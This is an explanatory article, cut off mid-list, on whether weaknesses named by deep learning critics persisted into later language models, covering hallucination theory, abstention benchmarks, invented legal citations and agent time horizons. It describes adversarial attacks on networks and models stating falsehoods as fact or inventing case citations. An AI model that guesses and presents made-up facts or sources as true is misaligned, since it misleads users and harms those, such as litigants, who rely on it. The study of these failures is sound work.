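# Limitations named by deep learning skeptics that persisted into later models

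## What did the skeptics claim, and what counts as a limitation persisting?

Deep learning is the method behind today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Engineers set up a neural network, a large collection of simple computing units arranged in layers, and train it on data. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and slightly adjusts the connections between units until the two are close. The method became dominant after 2012, when one such network nearly halved the previous error rate on a hard image recognition test.

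A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and to reason. It is auto-regressive, meaning that it produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, predicting each from the tokens before it. Much of the improvement in language models has come from scaling, which means making the network larger and training it on more data with more computing power. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and other researchers at OpenAI reported that language models got better at prediction in a regular way as they were scaled up. Many people in the industry took these regularities, which the researchers called scaling laws, as a reason to keep building larger models.

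Meanwhile, several researchers were publishing criticisms of these systems. Most of them had worked on deep learning themselves. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping to create deep learning. François Chollet, then at Google, wrote Keras, a software library for building neural networks. Gary Marcus and Brenden Lake, both at New York University, came to the subject from the study of human cognition. All four were skeptics in the sense that they argued deep learning had serious limits. Whether they also expected progress to stop varies from one text to the next.

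### The weaknesses they named

The longest list is in a critical appraisal by Marcus, in *Deep Learning* (2018), which sets out ten concerns:

1. Deep learning needs very large amounts of data.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers poorly to changed situations.
3. It has no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a sentence.
4. It struggles with inferences that go beyond what a text states.
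5. Its inner workings are opaque.
6. It makes little use of existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics.
7. It cannot inherently tell causation from correlation.
8. It presumes a largely stable world.
9. It approximates well, but its answers "often cannot be fully trusted".
10. Engineers find it hard to build dependable systems with it.

Marcus traced several of these ten limitations, including the need for large amounts of data and the ease of fooling a network, to a single problem, which is that networks interpolate well between their training examples but extrapolate badly beyond them. He illustrated this with an experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks on the function f(x) = x using only even numbers, written in binary. The networks then handled some new even numbers correctly, but given 15 they returned 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so no training example required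 the output unit for the last digit to switch on or pushed the network toward copying that digit. A person would infer that the rule is to repeat the input, but the networks had learned a different rule that agrees with it on even numbers. The experiment cannot by itself establish how much larger networks behave, but Marcus argued that the same kind of failure still occurred in the deep networks of 2017.

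Chollet had described much the same thing a few months earlier. In The Keras Blog's *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), he distinguished local generalization, or coping with inputs very close to the training data, from extreme generalization, or adapting to radically new situations with little or no new data. He argued that a deep network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few. In his geometric explanation, a network's layers combine into one continuous mapping from inputs to outputs, and training determines that mapping only where examples are dense.

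Two years later, Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, added a middle level called broad generalization. This is the ability to handle a whole category of tasks without further human help, including situations that the system's developers did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have it. Chollet also argued that developers with unlimited training data can produce skill at any particular task, so a high score does not necessarily show that a system generalizes. The paper introduced ARC, a set of puzzles designed to make this difficult. Researchers now usually call an input out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data in a way that matters for the task.

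The complaint about data is older than either of these. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) illustrated it with Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping across moving ice floes. DeepMind's game-playing network trained on about 924 hours of Frostbite and reached less than 10% of the level of a professional gamer who had practiced for about two hours. Improved versions got to 83% and 96%, though one of them had reached only about 46% after 231 hours. Two of the authors watched two minutes of expert play on video, then matched the professional within 15 to 20 minutes of practice.

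The comparison measures sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of data or experience. One objection is that the comparison is unfair, since people come to a new game with years of experience and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues accepted that difference and said it was their point. They argued that people never start from scratch, and that a machine that learns like a person would need comparable prior knowledge. Their argument leaves open whether training on enough other material could supply that knowledge.

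Chollet and Marcus also pointed to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose, often slightly, to make a network get them wrong. In Chollet's example, adding a computed pattern too faint for people to notice made a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Marcus's examples included lightly defaced stop signs that networks misclassified as speed limit signs. He reported a similar weakness in systems that answer questions about a text. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into the passages, mean accuracy across sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%.

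By 2022 language models had become the skeptics' main target, and a central complaint was that the models made up facts. In his 2022 Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus described OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as fluent and unreliable. Given a story about someone who stirs a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 generated an ending in which the person drinks it and dies. A newer OpenAI system generated the statement that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain recover from meditation. "Hallucination" is now the standard term for a false statement in a model's output that reads as fact.

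LeCun offered a structural explanation for such errors. In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a July 2023 talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) supposed that each token has some probability e of leading outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and unrecoverable, an answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks toward zero as answers get longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies this assumption about errors as the doubtful part of the argument. LeCun concluded, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)," and used the same words in slides for a Harvard talk (LeCun, 2024).

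### Three kinds of claim

These texts mix statements that need different kinds of evidence. The most basic is a diagnosis, a claim that a system has a certain weakness for a certain reason. An example is the heading of Marcus's first concern, "Deep learning thus far is data hungry". Tests on existing systems can confirm or refute a diagnosis, but it implies nothing about future systems.

A second kind of claim is that scaling alone will not fix the weakness. Chollet wrote in 2017 that more layers and more training data "can only superficially palliate some of these issues". LeCun said that scaling up auto-regressive large language models "will not take us" to human-level AI. Lake and colleagues were more tentative. They thought the hope that far more data and computing power would suffice was worth exploring, but "we are not sure it is a realistic one".

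The strongest form of this second claim is that a method has a capability ceiling, a level of performance it cannot pass however much anyone scales it. Chollet wrote that even with millions of product descriptions, each paired with the source code engineers wrote to meet it, you could not train a deep learning model to read a description and generate the code. He considered programming out of reach for these models "no matter how much data you throw at them". Language models now routinely write software from plain-language requests, so the ceiling was not where he put it. He was writing about the techniques of 2017, and later models differ in design and training. But his stated reason, that a network is a chain of continuous transformations, also applies to each step of the later models.

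Stall forecasts, the third kind of claim, are predictions that progress will slow sharply or stop within some period. The skeptics made fewer pure forecasts of this kind than their reputation suggests. The clearest example is Chollet's remark in December 2017 that for most problems where deep learning had brought transformative gains, such as vision and speech, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Even that remark covers only the problems on which deep learning had already done best.

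Marcus put that remark at the head of his 2018 paper, which is itself hard to classify. In the opening section, he asked whether deep learning is approaching a wall and answered that it "may well be". This is a hedged forecast of a stall, with no date or measure by which to score it. He added in the same section that deep learning "is not likely to disappear, nor should it". Nine of the ten headings contain "thus far" (the exception is the one about a stable world), so as written they describe the field at the end of 2017 and make no claim about its future. Marcus even granted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique.

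He proposed keeping deep learning as one tool among many and combining it with symbolic systems, programs that apply explicit rules to symbols as algebra does. When he warned of a downturn, he mostly meant a collapse of funding and interest. He feared another "AI winter" like that of the 1970s if hyped products such as driverless cars disappointed. He stood by his diagnoses and argued that general intelligence will take more than deep learning, and he leaned toward expecting a stall in progress without quite predicting one.

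Marcus's 2022 essay states its claim without qualification in the title but hedges it in the text. He wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits", "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited work from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent without becoming more trustworthy. He also objected that scaling laws track word prediction rather than comprehension, and that they are observed trends that might not hold forever.

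Marcus has since described the essay in two ways. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), he acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but said the essay was really about the obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough. He added that he would now slightly soften the title. But in an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he took credit for coining the phrase "diminishing returns" in that same essay, though the phrase already appears in Chollet's 2017 remark. The rapid progress since 2022 tests the essay's claim if that claim was about diminishing returns, but does not count against it if the claim was that scaling is insufficient for general intelligence.

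Chollet and LeCun distanced themselves further from any prediction that AI progress would stall overall. Chollet's 2019 paper describes the history of AI as a slow climb from no generalization toward broader kinds, with a new stage just beginning. His companion post on The Keras Blog, *The future of deep learning* (2017), expected a move to models capable of abstraction and reasoning. In his MIT slides, LeCun put human-level AI "years to decades" away and said there was "no question" that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain. In 2026, however, he told an audience at Brown University that even a convincing path to human-level AI would at best emerge within the next five years.

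LeCun made one forecast with a date. According to a listener's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), he said in May 2023 that in five years no one in their right mind would use auto-regressive language models, because better designs would have replaced them. *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?* (2023), from the university's news site, Northeastern Global News, quotes him calling the costly curation of data for these models "doomed to failure in the long-run". The forecast can be checked in 2028. It is about which method people will use, so fast progress in AI would neither confirm nor refute it.

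The notes also include the claim that putting a planner on top of a language model, or a chain of thought (intermediate steps that the model writes out before answering), "can solve the problem". It is unclear whether LeCun conceded this or the listener added it. This matters because current reasoning models write out intermediate steps but still produce one token at a time. They might be a counterexample to LeCun's argument, or the first part of the redesign he asked for.

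### Four fates of a limitation

A yes or no answer to whether a limitation "persisted" can mislead. The limitation may have been *removed*, so that it no longer occurs; *reduced*, so that it is rarer on the same test; *moved*, so that it is gone from the old tests but present on harder ones; or left *unchanged*, as common as before.

In a hypothetical case, a library uses a language model to answer questions about local history, and the staff test each model on the same 1,000 questions. The 2023 model gives false answers to 200 of them, and its successor to 20. A single screenshot would prove that the successor still gives false answers, but the rate has dropped from 20% to 2%, so the limitation is reduced. If the successor had also given 200 false answers, the limitation would be unchanged.

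Suppose a third model makes no errors on the test. The staff might call the problem removed, but 1,000 answers without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would still produce such a run about one time in twenty. They then write 1,000 harder questions, each of which requires combining several old records, and the third model gives false answers to 200. The limitation has moved to harder questions, and a report based on only one of the tests would describe it as either solved or unchanged since 2023.

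The total number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls. If the library answered 1,000 questions a day in 2023 and 20,000 a day with the second model, daily false answers rose from 200 to 400 even though the error rate fell from 20% to 2%. Readers would see more mistakes and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model had become worse.

In 2024, Marcus reviewed his own essay line by line and marked most lines "still true", including the statement that deep learning systems frequently succumb to stupid errors. The review gives no rates, so it shows that the errors still happened, but not whether they happened as often. He did report a reduction in toxic language, which appeared less in ordinary use, though users could still easily elicit it with deliberate tricks. He also wrote that he would change little in the essay apart from "updating the examples", and a need for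 new examples is what one would expect if some limitations had moved to different cases.

Enthusiasts tend to see a moved limitation as critics shifting the goalposts. Chollet replied in 2019 that a person who plays excellent chess must have used general intelligence to learn it, but a machine may have acquired the same skill another way, so its success at a chosen task never showed that it had general intelligence. This reply is fair where the critic named the broader ability in advance, as Chollet did with his grades of generalization, but weaker where the critic named the task itself, as he did with programming.

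Why an error rate falls also matters. If it falls because a bigger model was trained on more data, that is evidence against the claim that scaling will not help. If it falls because engineers connected the same model to a searchable archive, the skeptics can claim some credit. Marcus did so in 2024, arguing that retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents for the model to use, brings in the symbolic techniques he had long advocated.

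## Do language models still state falsehoods as facts?

Language models still state falsehoods as facts, though the best of them do so much less often than in 2025. The rate depends partly on what a model has learned and partly on whether its developers trained it to abstain, for example by saying "I don't know", when it would probably answer incorrectly. LeCun's argument about compounding errors doesn't account for abstention, since he assumed that every answer continues until it contains an error. Later theoretical work explains hallucination differently and reaches a milder conclusion.

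### Why predicting text produces false statements

Thousands of documents in a language model's training data give the same birth date for Albert Einstein, so when someone asks for it, the model puts nearly all of its probability on that date. The birthday of a dentist in a small town may appear in one document or in none. The model has learned from millions of other sentences that a date comes after "was born on", but it has learned almost nothing about which date belongs to this dentist, so its probability is spread over hundreds of them. The software draws one according to those probabilities and never checks the answer against a record. The reader gets a specific date, stated as fluently as Einstein's.

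Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala turned this intuition into a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Here, a model is calibrated if each group of statements it generates with roughly equal probability makes up about the same share of its output as of real text. Training a model to predict text pushes it toward calibration, because a miscalibrated model predicts text worse than it could.

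1. Count the facts that occur exactly once in the training data. Their share of all the training statements is a good estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will express a fact that is not in the data at all. (Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. The idea is that a fact seen once came very close to being a fact never seen.)
2. A calibrated model must therefore devote about the same share of its output to statements that are not in its training data.
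3. Among such statements, the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, and nothing in the data separates them. For each person there is one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. Nearly all of that share of the output is therefore false.

If a model trains on 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthdays are stated only once, the theorem implies that the share of false birthdays in the model's output is at least 20%, minus an allowance for any miscalibration and some small statistical terms.

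Kalai and Vempala's proof applies only if the training statements are independent draws from one source and the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nobody could work them out from other facts, as with birthdays. They pointed out that the proof gives no reason for a model to err on arithmetic, or on things that documents tend to mention repeatedly, such as published books and articles. Invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations, therefore need another explanation.

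In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions. They compared generating statements with the apparently easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones. Any generator can also sort statements, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability, and a calibrated model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate as a sorter. This result covers more than one-off facts, because a model will also sort badly, and therefore generate errors, if it is too small or too poorly designed to capture a pattern or if its training data contains falsehoods.

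Kalai, Nachum and colleagues did not regard hallucination as inevitable, since a model need not produce a date at all. They described a system that stores a fixed list of questions with their correct answers, does arithmetic with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates. Its output looks nothing like the text people write, so it is not calibrated and step 2 of the proof does not apply to it. The theorem therefore applies to a model that has only been trained on prediction, but not to the product people use after further training.

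The theory differs from LeCun's view on the remedy. If Kalai and his co-authors are right, the remedy is to train the same kind of network to abstain when its probabilities are too spread out. That works only if the network's internal state carries some usable signal of which facts it has learned, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

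Hallucination persisted after further training, even though such training could teach models to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blamed the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. On 100 questions where a model has a 30% chance of being right, it can expect 30 points if it always guesses and none if it always abstains. If each wrong answer instead loses k points, a guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7k points on average, which is above zero as long as k is below 3/7, or about 0.43. With a penalty of a quarter of a point, guessing still gains an average of 0.125 points per question, while with a penalty of a full point it loses 0.4.

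In general, if a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). With no penalty (k = 0), any chance above zero is enough. The paper's proposed remedy was to choose a confidence threshold t and solve the formula for the penalty, which is t/(1 − t) points. The test's instructions would state both and ask for an answer only when confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 75% implies a penalty of three points.

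OpenAI's post presenting the paper compared two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that shows only the percentage of right answers would rank o4-mini slightly higher, although it made nearly three times as many false statements.

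The arithmetic is correct, but it only describes what a model would do if its developers trained it purely to maximize such scores. The paper's evidence of how far developers did this is indirect. Nearly all of the ten popular tests it reviews gave no credit for abstaining. Developers also have commercial reasons to prefer a model that answers, since users may dislike one that keeps declining.

### What a test that penalizes guessing has found

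*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or threw out the ambiguous ones. The models answer without a search engine or other tools, which would lower their error rates, and are instructed that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

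Another language model sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. Writing c, p, i and a for the number of answers in each group, in that order, the benchmark reports three measures:

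- Accuracy is c/(c + p + i + a), the share of all questions answered correctly.
- The hallucination rate is i/(p + i + a). Of the questions that the model did not get right, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer.
- The index, now called the net score, is 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a). It runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so a guess pays only if it is more likely right than wrong.

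The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the combined number of wrong answers and abstentions. It is easily mistaken for the share of all questions answered wrongly or the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The rate can rise while the number of false statements stays the same. If a model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20, its rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to the 20 it abstained on, it gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and its rate rises to 100%.

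The table shows how five models did on the original 6,000 questions. The figures for the first three come from the 2025 paper and from the launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The figures for Anthropic's two Fable models come from an Artificial Analysis announcement (2026). The shares of wrong and remaining answers, and most of the index scores, are calculated using the definitions.

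| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partially correct | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 each gave wrong answers to about 22% of questions, but their hallucination rates were 26% and 64%, respectively. Haiku, a small model, had not learned most of the answers and usually abstained, while Fable 5 had learned far more but usually guessed when it didn't know.

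When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledged this as a weakness of the measure. Within days Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13 points. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the gain came mainly from the model's accuracy, which was 14 percentage points above the previous best. The model's hallucination rate was 88%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Google's next version cut that rate by 38 points. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis had recorded a top score of 44 on the original questions, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

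Much of that rise in scores came from models learning more facts. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1, correct answers rose from 36% of questions to 67%, while wrong answers fell only from 31% to 24%. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Compared with Fable 5, its correct and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, and the two changes cancel out in the index.

### The trade-off between knowledge and abstention

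In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a new version of 3,000 questions. It dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower as a result, and the company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. It has since published some of the new questions, but memorization does not seem to be inflating the results, since net scores on the public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

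Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' new version of the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68%. Its net score is 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Fable has the third-highest net score and Argon is outside the top three, so Argon's accuracy cannot be much above 48%. A secondary table of the results is consistent with these estimates, giving Fable 68.4% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate, and Argon 48.3% and 4.3%.

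On those figures, out of every 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 answers 684 correctly and 221 wrongly. Argon answers 483 correctly and 22 wrongly, and abstains on nearly all of the remaining 495. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives 463 for Fable and 461 for Argon, so their index scores differ by only 0.2 on the 100-point scale, even though Fable makes about ten times as many false statements.

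Fable and Argon tie only when a wrong answer loses one point. If it loses a quarter of a point, as it might for someone collecting ideas to check later, Fable leads by about 63 to 48. If it loses three points, Argon leads by about 42 to 2. A lawyer or a pharmacist would probably set the penalty higher still. Which model hallucinates less, in the sense that matters to users, therefore depends on how much a false statement would harm the particular user.

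Developers can still improve on both sides at once. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score on the same leaderboard, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%, which means it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Compared with Argon, it got some ten points more right and under three points more wrong. Abstention by itself, however, takes no great ability. In a snapshot of the older version, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. This means it gave a wrong answer to only about one in a hundred of the questions it did not get right. The result supports the reply to the theorem, that a model free to abstain can avoid nearly all of these errors, but it also shows that such a model may be of little use.

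The grading incentive has also started to change. Accuracy on this benchmark makes up 10% of the company's overall Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. On the figures above, Argon scores about 9.6 of those 15 points and Fable 5.1 about 8.3. A developer who wants to rank well now has a reason to train models to abstain, at least at current models' levels of knowledge.

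The questions behind all these numbers are deliberately hard, so a model that gets 22% of them wrong does not get 22% of everyday questions wrong. The rates that developers publish for their own models also deserve less weight than outside tests. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's launch post first gave its hallucination rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% a few hours later, according to archived copies described in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. Both versions of the page show a large drop from one model to the next, and LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also reports a significant reduction in its account of independent evaluations, so the improvement seems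 real even though the exact rates are uncertain.

Not every release improves on the last. In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy on the new questions, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The next day, *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, listed a rising hallucination rate among developers' complaints about GPT-6.2. Together, these reports suggest the same pattern that Fable 5.1 showed, with more right answers and more false ones, though users' complaints are much weaker evidence than a benchmark.

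### Long conversations and invented citations

Short questions with short answers are the easiest to grade, and perhaps also the easiest to decline to answer. In a long answer, the model must repeatedly decide whether to include a detail. Dongyang Fan and colleagues tested this in *HalluHard* (2026), with 950 opening questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, each followed by further turns of conversation. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. Grading software then fetched the source, if it existed, and checked whether it supported the claim. The best combination they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Stronger models have come out since, so that figure is a better guide to the test's difficulty than to how models perform in late 2026.

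This test separates citations of documents that do not exist from citations of real documents that do not support the claim, two failures that look alike to a reader. Search helps more with the first than the second, because finding a real source is easier than reading it correctly. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark with 120 tasks, is stricter about both. Artificial Analysis compares each finished document with the source files supplied for the task, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Such a high penalty is about right for a court filing.

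Courts have had the most visible trouble with invented sources. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline. Their brief had cited six court decisions that ChatGPT made up. A case citation has a rigid form (two parties, a volume, a page, a court and a year), so a model can produce a convincing one that matches no real case. A lawyer may also ask for a precedent supporting a particular point when none exists, and a model trained to be helpful may invent one.

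Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly false citations. It had more than 500 cases by November 2025. Charlotin said that about two new cases a week came in before that spring, and two or three a day by autumn. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves.

The count shows that the harm is real and continues, but it does not show that models were getting worse, because it is not adjusted for how many legal documents were drafted with AI. Far more people were drafting them this way in 2025 than in 2023, many of them probably with free or older models, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for false citations. These changes raise the count even if each model invents fewer cases than the one before. The count also understates the total, because the database leaves out false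 citations that nobody noticed or that no court wrote about.

Hallucination fits *reduced* best. On the same 6,000 questions, the best index rose from 4.8 to 44 in about ten months. On another factuality test, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory, and 55% fewer on questions answered with search. *Removed* is too strong because even a model as cautious as Argon still gets about one hard question in fifty wrong. There is some case for *moved*, since conversations with cited sources remain difficult, but models also still make errors on the older, simpler tests.

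LeCun's claim that the problem cannot be fixed without a major redesign looks doubtful, because the problem has lessened in models that still produce one token at a time. Marcus's complaint that larger models became more fluent without becoming more trustworthy has held up better. Jackson and colleagues found that 2025 models with high general ability did not reliably have low hallucination rates. Larger models tended to answer more questions correctly, but whether a model abstained on the rest seems to have depended more on its training than on its size.

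## Why do AI agents still fail on long tasks?

An AI agent is a language model working through a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. The model might run a program, read the error message, edit a file and run the program again, and continue for hundreds of steps. Agents finish a smaller share of long jobs than of short ones, and the usual explanation is that more steps mean more chances for an error. Suppose each step goes right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the job. The chance that 100 steps all go right is then 0.99^100, or about 37%.

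This calculation applies LeCun's argument about tokens to steps, and likewise assumes that errors are independent and permanent. But in much of what agents do, errors are not permanent, because a program that crashes produces an error message and the agent can often fix the fault. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine in ten of them, one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. Errors that go unnoticed at first are the most likely to ruin a long job. For example, an agent that misreads a requirement on step 5 may spend the other 95 steps writing working code for the wrong purpose.

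One error can also make another more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a complete plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models were more likely to make a mistake when the text in front of them already contained mistakes. Bigger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

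Because errors compound over a long task, a small improvement in accuracy per step can let an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, which might look like the diminishing returns in the study's title, even though the agent can now do jobs ten times as long.

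### Measuring the length of task an agent can finish

The usual measure of agents' progress on long tasks is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent has a stated chance of success. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and can be scored automatically. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A long task in METR's sense can't easily be split up, so 1,000 separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. An example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

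METR runs each agent several times on each task, marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

When p is 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is simply h. When p is 80%, the bracket equals 1/4.

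METR measured a 50% horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The model's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Putting both into the formula gives 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β is about 0.8. With that value, the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate.

In 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler model, which assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task (again in human time). The success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), which halves each time the task gets longer by h. The table compares the two models for GPT-5.

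| Success rate | Horizon on METR's curve | Horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | about half a minute | 2 minutes |

The last row is an extrapolation, and METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. An agent may not have a 99% horizon at all, because if it fails more than one in a hundred trivial tasks, it won't reach 99% at any task length.

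Ord's model overestimates GPT-5's performance on short tasks. It predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the reported figure was 25 minutes. On long tasks, its estimates are lower than those from METR's curve. For a task that takes an expert eight hours, it implies a 9% success rate, compared with 27% from METR's curve.

A likely reason for the difference is that some tasks suit an agent much better than others of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin flip, all six attempts would have given the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Each task might still have its own constant failure rate. But GPT-5's failures depended heavily on the task, not just on bad luck accumulating over many steps.

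The data do not show which curve is right. In a spring 2026 analysis, METR fitted the data in about a dozen ways, including with a Weibull curve, which generalizes Ord's model by letting the failure rate rise or fall during a task. The Weibull curve predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting about as well as METR's standard curve did.

The same analysis found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and that these few failures strongly affect the fitted curve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. The 50% horizon fell because the original curve was shallow to fit the failures on easy tasks, and a shallow curve also predicts more success on very long ones.

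### Reliability and the 50% threshold

Marcus has objected to the headline figure, arguing that succeeding half the time is not reliability. The table supports his objection for GPT-5. Someone who needed a 90% chance of success could have given it tasks of about nine minutes, not two hours.

METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so horizons at higher success rates have probably grown similarly. Opus 4.6, tested about six months after GPT-5, had an 80% horizon of just over an hour, compared with 25 minutes for GPT-5. If the curve of success rate against task length keeps its shape, doubling the 50% horizon also doubles the 99% horizon. This is a good reply to the claim that reliability isn't improving, but it doesn't help someone who needs 99% reliability today, because doubling a half-minute horizon only extends it to a minute.

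How useful an agent with a 50% success rate is also depends on whether users can predict which tasks it will fail. If it always succeeds on the same half of its tasks, users can learn which ones those are and rely on it for them. But if it has a 50% chance of failing each task, they have to check all of its work.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured such differences. The team, based at Princeton, borrowed its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and divided reliability into four dimensions:

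- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
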